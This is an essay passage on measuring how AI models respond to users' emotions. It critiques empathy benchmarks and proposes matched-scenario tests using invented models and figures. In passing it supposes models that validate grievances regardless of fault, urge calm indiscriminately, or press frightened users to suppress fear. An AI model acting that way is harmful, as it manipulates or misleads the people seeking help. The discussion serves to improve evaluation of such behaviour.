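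None of these scores depends on whether the person had good reason for the feeling, or on what they decided afterwards. On empathetic understanding in Chinese, Doubao scored 560 Elo points above GPT-5, which under the usual formula means it would win about 96% of comparisons between them. A developer who trained a model to rank higher on this measure might get one that skilfully puts unspoken hurts into words, whether or not the person being blamed was at fault.

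In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can suit its emotional advice to someone's personality. They used GPT-5 and a smaller version of it to create 3,504 fictional users and 12,239 past conversations, in which the users talk about work and hobbies and reveal their personalities indirectly. The model being tested must infer a user's strongest trait, pick a strategy for regulating emotion that suits it, and reply to the user about something upsetting that has happened to them. Jiang and colleagues found that current personalisation methods mostly pick up superficial similarities in wording and don't learn how personality relates to strategy.

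Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show that a model gives good advice about decisions. The expected strategies come from research on which strategies people with certain traits tend to use, and those may not be the ones that help them decide well. The task also doesn't test whether the emotion is warranted. If the tenant's past conversations suggested anxiety, a model could earn credit for advice that suits anxious people whether or not the landlord had cheated the tenant.

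Audits like *SpecEval* check whether models follow their developers' written principles, so a model could pass while pressing frightened users to suppress their fear, as long as no principle covers it.

### Testing with matched scenarios

The tenant's message could be used for a more direct test. Researchers would write two versions of it with the same insults, capital letters and request for a ruinous review. One would add, "I have dated photos showing the flat was spotless." The other would add, "His records show I never paid the last month, and I've just checked and he's right." The tenant sounds equally angry in both, so any difference in the model's replies must come from the added facts.

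Suppose researchers write 100 such pairs. In one version of each, the emotion rests on a mistake and distorts the decision. In the other, the emotion is warranted and the person doesn't need to calm down. Model A urges calm in 90 of the 100 distorting cases and 40 of the warranted ones. The table compares it with two other invented models.

| Model | Urges calm when the emotion is distorting | Urges calm when it is warranted | Gap |
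|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 points |
| B, which tells everyone to calm down | 100 | 100 | 0 points |
| C | 60 | 5 | 55 points |

A company that published only the figures for distorting cases could advertise model A's 90%, but model B would score higher without telling the cases apart. The gap measures how well a model tells them apart. Model A's gap is 50 points, which means it handled both versions correctly in only 50 to 60 of the 100 pairs.

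The gap gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but in real conversations one kind may be more common or more harmful. If an emotion is distorting the person's decision in 100 of every 1,000 conversations, model A would urge calm correctly in 90 and wrongly in 360. Model C would urge it correctly in 60 and wrongly in 45. Model A would therefore be right to urge calm in 30 more conversations and wrong to in 315 more. It is the better choice only if the average benefit of urging calm correctly is more than 10.5 times the average harm of urging it wrongly.

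With 100 pairs, the test can't separate models A and C by their gaps alone. Chance could move model A's 50-point gap by about 10 to 13 points either way, so a difference of five points means little. Researchers would need many more pairs, covering fear as well as anger, and money, health and relationships as well as deposits.

Tests should also include cases in which an emotion is warranted but is still pushing someone towards a bad decision. For example, if an employee with no savings is about to resign because a manager broke a promise, the model should neither say "calm down" nor stay silent. The best reply may be to urge a delay while agreeing that the anger makes sense. Scorers would have to record whether the model urged the person to wait, to hide a feeling or not to feel it, since this is the distinction that matters most.

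People often leave the decisive fact out of their messages. Researchers could omit it from the tenant's first message and have a simulated tenant reveal it only if the model asks. They could then count how often the model urges calm before finding out what happened. A model that does well with all the facts might do badly on this version, which is closer to what the investor or the employee would type.

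The model's developer shouldn't decide alone which emotions are warranted. Independent judges could rate each scenario without seeing any replies, and researchers could keep only the scenarios they agree on. That would make the scoring fairer but exclude disputes such as whether a promotion should go to the longest-serving employee or the best seller. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles moral disagreement.

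Finally, researchers should repeat the test with operators' instructions in place. Suppose an employer adds "Keep staff calm and positive", and model A now urges calm in 95 of the distorting cases and 85 of the warranted ones. The gap between the two has fallen from 50 points to 10, but the only figure the company publishes, the one for distorting cases, has risen from 90 to 95.
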